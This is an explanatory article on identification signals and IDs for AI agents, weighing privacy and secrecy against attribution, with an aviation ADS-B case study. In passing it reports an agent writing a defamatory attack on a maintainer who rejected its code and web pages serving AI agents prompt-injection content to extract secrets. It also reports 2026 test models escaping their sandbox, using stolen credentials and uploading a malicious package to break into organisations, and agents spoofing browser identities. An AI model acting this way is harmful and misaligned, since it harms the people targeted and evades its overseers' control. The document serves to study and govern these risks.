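# Mandatory identification signals for AI agents and the case for operational secrecy

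## What an identification signal is and why some agents would withhold it

An identification signal is any message that reveals an agent's or vehicle's presence, type, identity or next action. Airliners send such messages by radio through equipment called ADS-B, and large ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Researchers, companies and governments now propose similar signals for AI agents, which are AI systems that buy things, send messages, change files or take other actions with limited human direction. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its counterparty is whoever it deals with, whether a person, a service or another agent. A signal can help a counterparty avoid harm and help a court trace any harm later, but it can also expose a shopper's budget or a warship's position.

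A small sale between two agents gives an idea of how much an identification signal could announce. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let agents built on its Claude models run a classified-ads market for 69 of its employees, with no human involved once bargaining began. In one sale from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a buyer's agent posted that it wanted a bicycle and could spend up to $100. A seller's agent offered an old folding bike for around $75, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they settled on $65. Anthropic ran several versions of the market in parallel, and in another version a weaker model, acting for the same seller, sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

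By its first post, the buyer's agent had revealed whose agent it was, what it wanted and how much money it had. Nobody disclosed which model ran each agent, and the participants did not notice the difference. They rated the weaker model's deals about as fair as the stronger one's (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle). A buyer's agent that knew it faced the weaker model could have made a lower opening offer, and a seller's agent that knew it was dealing with, for example, a used-bike trader rather than a colleague could have held out for more.

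### Four contents and three readers

An identification signal can convey four things: presence (that an agent is here), class (what kind of thing it is, for instance an AI and not a person), identity (which agent it is and which principal it works for), and intent (what it is about to do). *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for agent identifiers, called for them to show "whether and which" AI agents take part in an interaction. That covers presence, class and part of identity, but not intent.

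One message often carries several of these at once. Every browser or program that requests a web page sends a short text, the User-Agent string, that gives its name. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites, changing only this name between requests. When the name was that of the Firefox browser, 0.5% of sites refused. The figure rose to 5.7% for the name of an unknown bot and to between 18 and 28% for the names of AI products, depending on the product. A name such as ChatGPT-User reveals both the class and the maker, so a site that blocks only AI and a site that blocks only OpenAI will both refuse it.

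Identity needs more explanation than the signal's other contents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), a report on the autumn meeting of the Internet's main standards body, includes the complaint that engineers have blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Thousands of people may run the same shopping agent. Each copy has its own instructions, memory and tools, and may start further agents to do part of the job. If one copy overspends, an identifier for the software cannot show which copy it was. An identifier for the copy could, but it would not necessarily reveal who owns it.

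Signals also differ in who can read them. A broadcast reaches everyone nearby, including strangers. A message to the counterparty reaches only the other side of a deal. A record for an authority, such as a court or regulator, may stay closed unless something goes wrong. Car number plates combine a broadcast with a record for an authority, since anyone in the street can read the plate, but the link from plate to driver sits in a registry. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use this comparison for AI agents and stress that linking an agent to a legal person does not require publishing the person's name. Only authorised parties might see the name, or a counterparty might learn only that some real person is responsible.

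### Avoiding harm and tracing it afterwards

People want identification signals for two purposes, which favor different designs. One is to avoid harm in the moment. Suppose two agents are editing the same customer database. Before either changes a record, it needs to know that the other is there and which records the other is about to change, but it doesn't need to know who pays for the other. A signal for avoiding harm should therefore mostly convey an agent's presence, class and intent, in a form that anyone who might get hurt can read at once.

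Identity does have some use here, because a counterparty may want to avoid someone who behaved badly before. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that trade repeatedly. When the seller's agent asks more than the buyer's limit, future sales become less likely, but only if the buyer can attribute the offer to that seller. Without attribution, the seller loses nothing by asking too much. The buyer doesn't need a legal name for this, only a way to recognise the same seller next time.

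The other purpose is attribution, which means tracing an action to the agent that took it and then to the responsible principal. Attribution requires a record of the agent's identity that outlasts the encounter, and an authority that can open that record. The identifying information does not need to reach bystanders.

An agent can announce its class without giving anyone a way to trace its principal, as a case from early 2026 shows. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, describes turning down code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. An attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent had identified itself as an AI agent from the start, but this class signal did not help identify the operator. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched between models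 from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did. In mid-February, the operator came forward anonymously, as The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh could only guess what had happened, and put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction, 20% that the operator directed the attack, and 5% that a human had only pretended to be an AI. A sealed record of the operator's name would have settled who was responsible. It would not have warned Shambaugh beforehand, though it might have made the operator more careful.

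### Reasons for secrecy

The first reason to withhold an identification signal is personal privacy. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Anyone who reads the agent's stated intent learns about the medical condition, the budget and the job hunt, which is far more than a tracker could learn from visits to airline websites. No single party to the booking needs all of that information, and Flanagan particularly worries about an identifier that lets separate services combine what they know.

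Commercial plans are worth money to the other side. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra, who estimated that personalised prices raised a seller's expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay, by 23%. But more than 60% of the consumers got a lower price. A buyer may therefore gain from being identified if the seller would recognise them as thrifty, while buyers who would pay a lot have the most reason to stay unidentified.

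An agent can reveal the most its buyer would pay even if it never mentions a budget. In experiments reported in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an agent shopped for headphones on behalf of an invented consumer, such as a consultant who travels a lot. The consumer's description contained no budget. A second model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the most the buyer would pay. On average, its estimate rose by a dollar for every dollar of the true figure, and by 93 cents after the researchers removed every personal detail from the transcript. The agent had revealed the buyer's limit through the features it asked about and the price gaps it considered. When agents received only a budget and an order to keep it secret, the estimate rose by much less, about 21 cents per dollar.

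It is less certain that a seller's agent can exploit what it learns. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents the other side's preferences. The agents understood them but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers influenced the outcome more than either side's priorities did. Similarly, the seller's agent in the bicycle sale could read that the buyer had $100 but asked for only $75. Buyers would be unwise to rely on this, though, because it is a weakness of particular models. A seller can also feed the same information to ordinary pricing software, which doesn't need negotiating skill.

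Security work often depends on going unrecognised. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) explains that some malicious websites keep lists of the addresses that security companies use and serve those visitors a harmless page. A scanner that identifies itself to such a site would therefore inspect the harmless page instead of the one shown to victims.

Identification signals are a problem for armed forces because anyone can receive them. A warship that broadcasts its position and course so that a ferry can keep clear also reveals them to an enemy. Aviation and shipping rules deal with this through exemptions, which let some actors legally withhold a signal that others must send.

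Agents may also withhold the signal to avoid being targeted themselves. Zychlinski built a test site that recognised AI agents and showed only them a page designed to make them give up a secret. The attack worked on a coding agent with each of three companies' models. A year later, Chen and colleagues looked for special treatment of agents on real websites and found that pages written only for agents were rare. Sites more often refused the agent. One that called itself ChatGPT-User was refused by 21% of top sites, got a different page from a browser on 5% and got the same page on 74%.

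People also treat counterparties worse when they think they are AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 participants bargained online in groups of three over how to split 12 points, and any two players could close a deal. Every player was human, but some were presented to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less per round. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and the rest came from deals that left them out. The gap hardly shrank when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, which suggests that labeling an agent as AI lowers what its principal earns.

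That result may not carry over to every setting. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either a chatbot or another person. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate. Once the players could exchange messages, people cooperated with the chatbot no less than with a human. But their most common strategy against a human was to copy the other player's last move, while against the chatbot it was to cooperate unconditionally.

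### Silence, pseudonyms and false signals

An agent that withholds information may send no signal, use a pseudonym or lie, and each leaves the counterparty in a different position. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed public documentation for 30 prominent agents and, for 21 of them, found nothing about disclosing by default that they are AI. Missing documentation does not prove that these agents send no signal, but a counterparty could hardly count on one. Without a signal, the counterparty has to rely on whatever else it can observe.

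A pseudonym is an identifier that does not reveal the principal. "MJ Rathbun" was one. Readers could follow what the agent did, reply to it and block it, but they could not find the person behind it. An agent may keep a pseudonym for years, change it daily or show a different one to each counterparty. Signals are unlinkable if observers cannot tell whether they came from the same agent or principal. Unlinkability stops services from combining their records on Flanagan's traveller, but it also lets an agent that cheats escape its reputation. A principal behind a pseudonym can still be identified under identity escrow, in which a third party stores the link between the two and releases it only on set conditions, such as a court order. Chan and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility of such a trusted intermediary.

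Sending a false signal is called spoofing. Six of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues used a User-Agent string like that of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. Whether this is a lie or a kind of silence is debatable, since software that drives an ordinary browser sends the browser's name by default. People also pose as AI. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study that estimated they produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

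A false signal can do more damage than silence because the reader, whether human or AI, acts on it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 language models questions together with seven identical wrong answers from supposed fellow participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label and 17.4% when they were labeled "AI assistant". The effect mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, falsely told models in a game about contributing to a common pot that they were playing against themselves. Contributions rose under some instructions and fell under others, by up to four points out of ten. With reworded instructions, the largest shift was little more than one point. These are older models and a toy game, so the sizes mean little,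 but an easily faked label did change the result.

Websites face the same difficulty, because anyone can type "ChatGPT-User" into a User-Agent string. Chen and colleagues requested pages with a copy of a vendor's page-fetching system that used the system's name but could not prove it. The vendor's own system, using that name from a network address the vendor had published, received 77% of the pages the copy was refused. Most of the refusals also disappeared when the copy identified itself as a browser. An honest agent that cannot prove its name is therefore refused more often than one that pretends to be a browser.

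### Digital signatures and public keys

A digital signature lets a reader check where a message came from without trusting the network that carried it. The sender's software first generates a pair of long, matching numbers. The sender keeps one secret, the private key, and publishes the other, the public key. To sign a message, the software calculates a signature from the message and the private key, then sends it with the message. The reader runs a second calculation on the message, the signature and the public key. It succeeds only if the matching private key made that signature and nobody has altered the message since. The sender can publish the public key freely because working out the private key from it would take far more computing power than anyone has.

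A digital signature is better than a password for proving a name to strangers, because they can check it without seeing the private key. Anyone who receives a password can use it to impersonate the sender. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests in this way. The website checks each signature against a public key that OpenAI has published.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact message, but the reader needs another source to learn whose key it is. That source could be the owner's official website or a certificate, which is a third party's signed statement that a key belongs to a particular name. Anyone who steals the private key can produce equally valid signatures. Anyone can also copy a signed message and send it again, so in careful designs the signer includes the time and intended recipient in the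 signed message, and readers reject messages that are old or addressed to someone else.

An agent can sign messages without giving a name by using a key that no public record ties to its principal. The key serves as a pseudonym. A counterparty can verify that it is dealing with the same key holder as last week and learn nothing else. If the agent uses a different key for each counterparty, two services can't link its activity by comparing keys alone. An escrow holder can keep the list of which keys belong to whom. A signature on a statement of intent, such as "I am about to buy one bicycle", proves which key holder made the statement, but the counterparty has to find out by other means whether the agent then buys a bicycle.

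## Proposals to give AI agents IDs

The present form of agent IDs comes from three papers by Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and various co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents*, from January 2024, suggested identifiers as one of three ways to learn who uses agents and for what, along with monitoring agents as they act and keeping logs. Five months later, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the identifier into a design, crediting a 2023 paper by Shavit and colleagues with a preliminary discussion of the idea. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, from January 2025, placed IDs among other shared systems that agents might need, such as ways to undo a mistaken action.

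### One ID for each instance

In this design, an ID refers to an instance, meaning one user together with one history of interaction. For a chatbot, that is roughly a single chat session. If an attacker hijacks one instance by hiding commands in a web page it reads, an ID for the model would not distinguish it from thousands of harmless ones. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that a model hash, a short code calculated from a model's files, can group agents that run the same release but can't tell them apart.

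Existing identifiers don't follow an instance from one service to the next. A user account covers all of a user's agents, and an access token, which lets a program log in to a service, usually works only there. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that gathers recommendations for its user across many websites, malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's token, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If every forum had the agent's ID, they could all report it to the deployer, the company that runs the AI for its users. Several complaints about one ID would give the deployer a reason to shut that instance down, even if the user never noticed the problem.

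Besides the identifier, an ID contains or links to attributes, which can be any information about the instance that a counterparty might want. *IDs for AI Systems* tentatively recommends starting with a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. *Visibility into AI Agents* had a longer list, called an agent card, which could also show the agent's goal, its tools and permissions, how easily a human can intervene, who the user is, and which people the agent has dealt with.

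A complete agent card would reveal a lot. For Flanagan's traveller, the goal alone could reveal the job interview and the medical condition. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest showing different attributes to different readers. A user's name might be shown only to government authorities, and including it at all may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company uses AI to work with critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that anyone who receives a name can pass it on. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues later separated the ID from the link to a legal person and from certificates about the agent's behavior. An ID can contain either, both or neither.

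### Issuing and checking IDs

The deployer would normally issue the ID. Because it runs the system, it can create a new ID whenever a user opens a new chat and add it to every request that the instance sends to another service. People who run an agent on their own computer have no deployer to do this for them. Both 2024 papers suggest an automatic service modeled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates to websites, but they leave the details open. Without such a service, these people would have to switch to a company's agents or lose access to websites that require an ID.

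Before relying on an ID, a counterparty has to rule out three kinds of fraud. The usual encryption of web traffic prevents attackers from altering the ID in transit. The deployer's digital signature prevents them from making up an ID and attributing it to a respectable deployer. To stop them from copying a genuine ID onto a different agent, the deployer has to tie the ID to the particular message the instance is sending, for instance by signing the two together.

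A genuine ID can still contain wrong information. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. A certificate can even be a sign that its holder is less trustworthy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe (now TrustArc) were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Chan and colleagues call this adverse selection, which here means that less trustworthy sites were more likely to seek certification.

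### Copies and sub-agents

Instances of an AI system can be copied and combined, so a deployer needs rules for when to issue a new ID. If a user reopens a saved session, Chan and colleagues would tentatively keep the old ID, since earlier incidents may help predict how the instance will behave. If the user asks for a second answer to the same question and continues both conversations, each branch gets its own ID, linked to their common ancestor, because the two can develop differently. An instance that combines several older ones gets a new ID linked to each of them. If a user gives the system extra training, the part of the ID that represents the system also changes.

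Users can easily break these links. They can paste an old session into a new one, which the deployer will treat as unrelated. They can also write software that combines the answers of two companies' models, so neither company sees the resulting agent. A deployer could look for similarities between one user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high.

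Anyone who has a model's files can run as many copies as they like. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) therefore conclude in *AI Identity* that nobody can enforce one ID per instance without tying each ID to a particular piece of hardware. They also note that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that correctly shows what an agent is can't guarantee what the agent will do.

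### A scam call, step by step

*IDs for AI Systems* describes a hypothetical fraud in which a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers. Each sub-agent asks an internet phone service to place calls and presents its own ID, which names the sub-agent's deployer and links to the first agent's ID. The service stores the sub-agent's ID in its record of the call.

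Some of the victims complain to the phone company, which informs the police. The police find the IDs in the call records and contact the deployers, with a warrant for their logs if needed. They then follow the links from the sub-agents to the first agent, whose deployer can look up the user's account.

In this story, the ID doesn't help the person who answers the phone. It only helps with attribution, and Chan and colleagues make modest claims about how much. The police could already ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' network addresses, so the ID might only save time. A scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing deployers that don't issue them or by running the agents at home. The phone service could respond by requiring an ID before it places calls.

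The links between agents are the most useful part of the design because they could connect activity that no single company sees. Links could have joined the partial records that several model providers held of MJ Rathbun. This would have required every provider to issue IDs and to ask for the previous one whenever the agent switched providers, because an operator could stay hidden by using a single provider that didn't ask.

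### Limited experiments and slower service

Chan and colleagues recommend "limited experimentation" with IDs. They think IDs are most warranted where AI can have a large impact on the world, such as in financial transactions or contact with people. A payment service could try limiting how many requests agents that present no ID can make in a given time, but it should still let them use the service. *Visibility into AI Agents* was more cautious. It called for more research before anyone used identifiers in practice and favored voluntary standards, which could show where identifiers help before governments write them into law. It also suggested that courts could treat people who run their own agents more leniently if they had followed such a standard.

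Neither paper rules out making IDs mandatory. *IDs for AI Systems* says that governments could require banks and other highly consequential services to obtain IDs for large transactions, but should limit any requirement to such settings. That leaves the rate limit for ordinary cases, where it would hinder a scammer who needs thousands of calls but not a thief who needs one bank transfer.

Privacy is one reason for the caution. An identifier alone reveals nothing about the user, but the times and details of an agent's activities might. Hackers could steal the deployer's list of which ID belongs to which account, or a government could demand it. Services could also record the IDs of the agents that use them, much as advertisers follow people around the web with cookies. An agent that runs for months under one ID would reveal much about its user's preferences, and companies or political campaigns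 could then try to influence what the agent buys or recommends.

Attackers could also use IDs. Zychlinski's test site could tell that a visitor was an AI agent, and an ID would let an attacker recognise a particular agent. Chan and colleagues warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that if logs of ID activity leaked, attackers could pick out valuable targets and see which websites they often use. The attackers could then plant hidden commands on those sites to make the agents hand over information or transfer their users' money. A stolen ID could also lead to an innocent user being accused. *IDs for AI Systems* says investigators should probably never treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

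Even a voluntary scheme could become hard to refuse. Chan and colleagues describe a future in which agents with IDs prefer to deal with one another because they can check each other's identity. People whose agents have no ID would then be at a severe disadvantage and might have to accept the loss of privacy that comes with one.

### Calls for compulsory registration

Since 2025, several expert bodies have adopted the idea of IDs that distinguish individual instances of an agent. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described them as too new to judge. By August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) listed them as a "foundational" control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made "traceable identity" a principle, with credentials that expire and that an agent can't pass on. It also asks deployers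 to recheck an agent when its underlying model changes.

Practice is well behind the proposals. Otsuka and colleagues examined ten standards, regulations and guidelines and found none that covered an agent's identity from its creation onward. The most mature ones identify a running program but don't show what its principal has authorised it to do. According to figures Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. When several agents share a key, the service they use can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

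Some legal scholars now want registration to be compulsory. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) calls for registration and identification regimes for autonomous agents. Hadfield, also a senior author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, uses "registration" to mean that nobody may legally take part in a market without being known to a government agency. The article gives a detailed scheme for advanced AI models. Developers would have to register their models, and commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check that a model was registered. The government could halt the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

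*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that any agent that takes economically significant actions belong to an "A-corp", a registered legal entity for AI agents, and present its credentials in each transaction. Businesses would have to verify these credentials, as banks verify their customers' identities. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting damage, and anyone who presented forged credentials could face criminal penalties. The counterparty would normally see which A-corp the agent belongs to, but not the principal behind it. Investigators could identify the principal later if necessary.

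CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) bases its argument on the history of the corporation. When businesses grew too sprawling for courts to find a responsible person, the law created an entity with a registered name and assets that a victim could sue for. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also borrows from corporate law, but relies partly on limited liability as an incentive to register. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), basic registration under Werbach's scheme would give an agent a unique identifier, and full registration would add a bond, which is money set aside as security. *Law at the Speed of AI* itself proposes that any registry also tie each agent to a responsible legal person and to the documents that define what the agent may do.

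Compulsory IDs are easiest to justify as a way to prevent deliberate abuse. Fraudsters would have good reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, so it would mostly identify people who meant no harm. *How to Count AIs* promises no new checks for humans who act for themselves. But even under a compulsory scheme, a business that checks only agents must first know which customers are agents, and Staufer and colleagues found that some agents' web traffic already resembles that of people. The business could ask everyone to prove that they are human, but that would put the burden back on people.

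Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design that falls between the two positions and came out of a 25-person workshop in August 2026. An agent's principal would register it with a third party and receive a pseudonym for it. Counterparties could ignore the pseudonym, check only that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile, such as what the agent is authorised to do. The registry or an escrow holder would keep the record linking the pseudonym to the principal. Agents might have to show ID for riskier activities, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. The scheme could start with existing standards and without a new law.

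The pseudonyms are "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means that an agent uses a different one with each counterparty. Counterparties then cannot link the signals they receive to the same agent, which protects privacy but removes an advantage of the original design. Each forum that the malfunctioning agent spammed would know it by a different name, so only the registry could tell that the forums' complaints concerned the same agent.

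### What an ID would have shown in the 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Nobody has rerun these incidents with agent IDs, so any claim about what IDs would have changed is an inference.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, would have benefited most clearly from an agent ID. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 actions by the autonomous agent that attacked it, but it still couldn't tell which model was responsible, or even whether a company was hosting that model. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its test. *Who Owns This Agent?*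 (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to step in. An ID that named OpenAI and the test run could have connected the two investigations as soon as Hugging Face found the intrusion.

The OpenAI agent that breached Hugging Face might well have sent its requests without an ID. In the design by Chan and colleagues, the deployer adds the ID to requests that an agent sends to services in the normal way. This agent had escaped from a closed test environment through an unknown software flaw, so its traffic would have carried an ID only if OpenAI had added one to everything that left its network. The agent also used stolen credentials, which point to their rightful owner. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the attack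 to several models, including one it had not yet released. An ID for any one of them would therefore have been incomplete, and the unreleased model might also have had no system card for an ID to link to.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. An ID in their server records would have helped only if someone had looked at the records or set an alarm for agents with such IDs. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records of 141,006 test runs, which it could do whether or not the organisations had received an ID.

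One of Anthropic's models reached some of its victims indirectly by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran the package. An ID on the upload would have shown PyPI where the package came from, but the 15 systems would have seen the ID only if PyPI had passed it on. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes that services pass IDs on to anyone an agent's action affects. Even an honest statement of intent would have been misleading, because the model had convinced itself that it was in a simulation and could have declared that it was solving an exercise.

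Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that carry no ID. An authorised body, such as a police force, plants a distinctive text where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference code in a support message. It then asks the companies that host AI models to search their logs from a narrow period for that text. A match leads to the account behind the agent, and the operator doesn't have to register or cooperate. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigations can solve individual cases, but expect the number of cases to be the difficulty. Their method works only while the agent is still reading what investigators plant, so it would not have helped organisations that had noticed nothing. It also can't trace agents whose operators run the model on their own hardware.

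## Aircraft: the military exception to ADS-B and the 2025 Washington collision

Aviation already has a mandatory identification signal with a legal exemption. Since January 2020, almost all aircraft in the busiest US airspace have had to broadcast their identity and position, but a 2019 rule lets government aircraft turn the signal off on sensitive missions. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter that was not broadcasting collided with an airliner near Washington, and 67 people died. Investigators did not attribute the collision to the missing broadcast, but their findings show how the exemption worked in practice. Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over how far to narrow it.

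### How ADS-B works

In Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft finds its position by GPS, and its ADS-B Out equipment broadcasts that position at least once a second, along with the aircraft's identity, altitude and speed. Ground stations pass the messages to air traffic controllers, who can track aircraft more precisely than with radar. Other aircraft can receive the messages directly if they have ADS-B In, which usually shows nearby traffic on a cockpit screen or a tablet. The display can also show which way each aircraft is moving, which helps a pilot guess what it will do next.

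US rules require ADS-B Out but not ADS-B In. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Washington collision, explains in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has only encouraged airlines and owners to install ADS-B In. An aircraft with only ADS-B Out broadcasts its position every second but can't receive broadcasts from other aircraft. If two such aircraft fly toward each other, any warning has to come from a controller or from different equipment.

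Large airliners carry a separate traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses their replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and approximate direction. The simplest reply, Mode A, contains only a temporary four-digit code. Mode C adds altitude, and Mode S adds a permanent address unique to the aircraft. Ground radar stations use the same replies, so an aircraft that has stopped broadcasting ADS-B may still appear on a controller's screen and on an airliner's TCAS.

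ADS-B messages are unencrypted, so anyone with an inexpensive receiver can read them, and flight-tracking websites combine data from many receivers into public maps. The messages also carry no digital signature, so a receiver can't tell from the message alone whether the aircraft it names sent it. ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, partly makes up for the missing signature by querying the other aircraft's transponder and checking the broadcast against the reply. If the broadcast is wrong, ACAS X can still work from the replies. A simpler alerting system designed for small aircraft depends on ADS-B alone and has no such check.

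### The 2019 rule

The Defense Department raised security concerns about constant broadcasting as soon as the FAA proposed it in 2007. The FAA's 2010 rule nonetheless required every aircraft with ADS-B Out to transmit at all times, with no exception for national security. Private flight tracking then improved quickly. In a series of meetings, the Defense Department, the FBI and other security agencies all warned the FAA that public access to live positions was harming their missions.

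The FAA created the exemption in *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019). It put the rule into force on the day of publication and asked for comments afterwards, because it feared a longer process would draw attention to the weakness while aircraft were still exposed.

Under the amended 14 CFR 91.225(f), an aircraft with ADS-B Out must still transmit at all times, with two exceptions. The first is that controllers may tell aircraft to stop when transmitting would interfere with air traffic control, which mostly happens when planes flying in formation set off needless alarms. The second is for security and requires the FAA's authorisation. The aircraft must be on a "sensitive government mission" for defense, homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement, and transmitting would have to compromise the mission's security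 or endanger the aircraft, its crew, or other people and property. The FAA's examples include combat air patrols, counter-drug flights, border surveillance and VIP transport.

The agencies had a good case for not broadcasting on some of these flights. A smuggler who can look up a surveillance plane on a phone will wait until it has gone, and an enemy who knows where an aircraft is can attack it. Private owners also object to public tracking, but Congress and the FAA have responded to them mainly by allowing changeable identifiers and limiting what others may do with the data.

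Before deciding to let these aircraft fly without broadcasting, the FAA considered having them broadcast under a masked identity, a kind of pseudonym. It rejected the idea because the flight path would still be public and would often identify the aircraft. Military aircraft regularly enter and leave airspace set aside for military use, and police surveillance planes fly low in recognisable patterns. At a meeting in June 2017, the agencies unanimously told the FAA that masking was not enough.

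Encryption could have hidden the messages from the public while leaving them readable to controllers. The FAA turned it down because nobody had a working encryption system for ADS-B, and promised to reconsider if one appeared.

Agencies could also have obtained permission not to transmit by petitioning the FAA for each exemption separately, but this would have been slower. They would have had to apply at least 120 days in advance, and the FAA would have been required to have several offices review every petition and to publish some of the details. Under the new rule, one office handled the requests.

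The drawback of this faster process was that nobody outside an agency checked whether its missions were really sensitive. The FAA said it would defer to each agency on sensitivity and assess only whether air traffic could accommodate flights that weren't broadcasting. It also chose to approve broad types of mission rather than individual flights, and to do so at the highest level of each agency, so the Defense Department would apply on behalf of all its services and units.

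The FAA wrote that it did not expect agencies to use the exemption routinely, but it did not limit the number of exempt flights. It also predicted that the exemption would not affect safety, because controllers would still receive signals from the aircraft's other equipment. At the time, the FAA had no data on how many flights its existing exemptions covered.

### The collision over the Potomac

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first listed the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach at Reagan National Airport. It also blamed the FAA for failing to review the route and act on warnings, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. The other causes it listed were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airplane, an overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots how inaccurate their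 altimeters could be.

The NTSB did not list the helicopter's lack of ADS-B Out transmissions among these causes or the contributing factors. It did cite two related problems as contributing factors: the alerting systems on both aircraft were too limited, and the FAA had failed to carry out earlier recommendations, including one on ADS-B In.

The helicopter, a Black Hawk, was flying south along the Potomac at night for one pilot's annual test with night vision goggles. American Airlines flight 5342 was arriving from Wichita with 64 people on board. A few minutes before the collision, the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, and they agreed. The approach to runway 33 passed over the helicopter route.

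In her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described the minutes before the collision. The controller told the helicopter crew about the airplane, but poor radio reception kept them from hearing the word "circling", which would have indicated that it was not heading for runway 1. The instructor pilot reported having the traffic in sight but was probably looking at a different airplane. About 20 seconds before impact, the controller instructed the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the words.

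The aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level. Helicopters were supposed to stay below 200 feet there, but the helicopter crew's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low. The NTSB analysed 523 helicopter flights on that stretch of the route and found that 260 had gone above the limit at some point.

The NTSB concluded that ADS-B Out on the helicopter would not have given the airline crew or the controller better information. The airliner had no ADS-B In, and nobody offered a certified version for that model at the time. The helicopter's transponder was answering queries in Mode S, so radar could track it and the airliner's TCAS could detect it.

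TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision but gave no direction. The airline had trained its pilots not to maneuver on this alert alone, and they were busy lining up with the runway. TCAS can also instruct pilots to climb or descend, but its designers had blocked those instructions below about 900 feet on descent to prevent false alarms from aircraft on the ground. The crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

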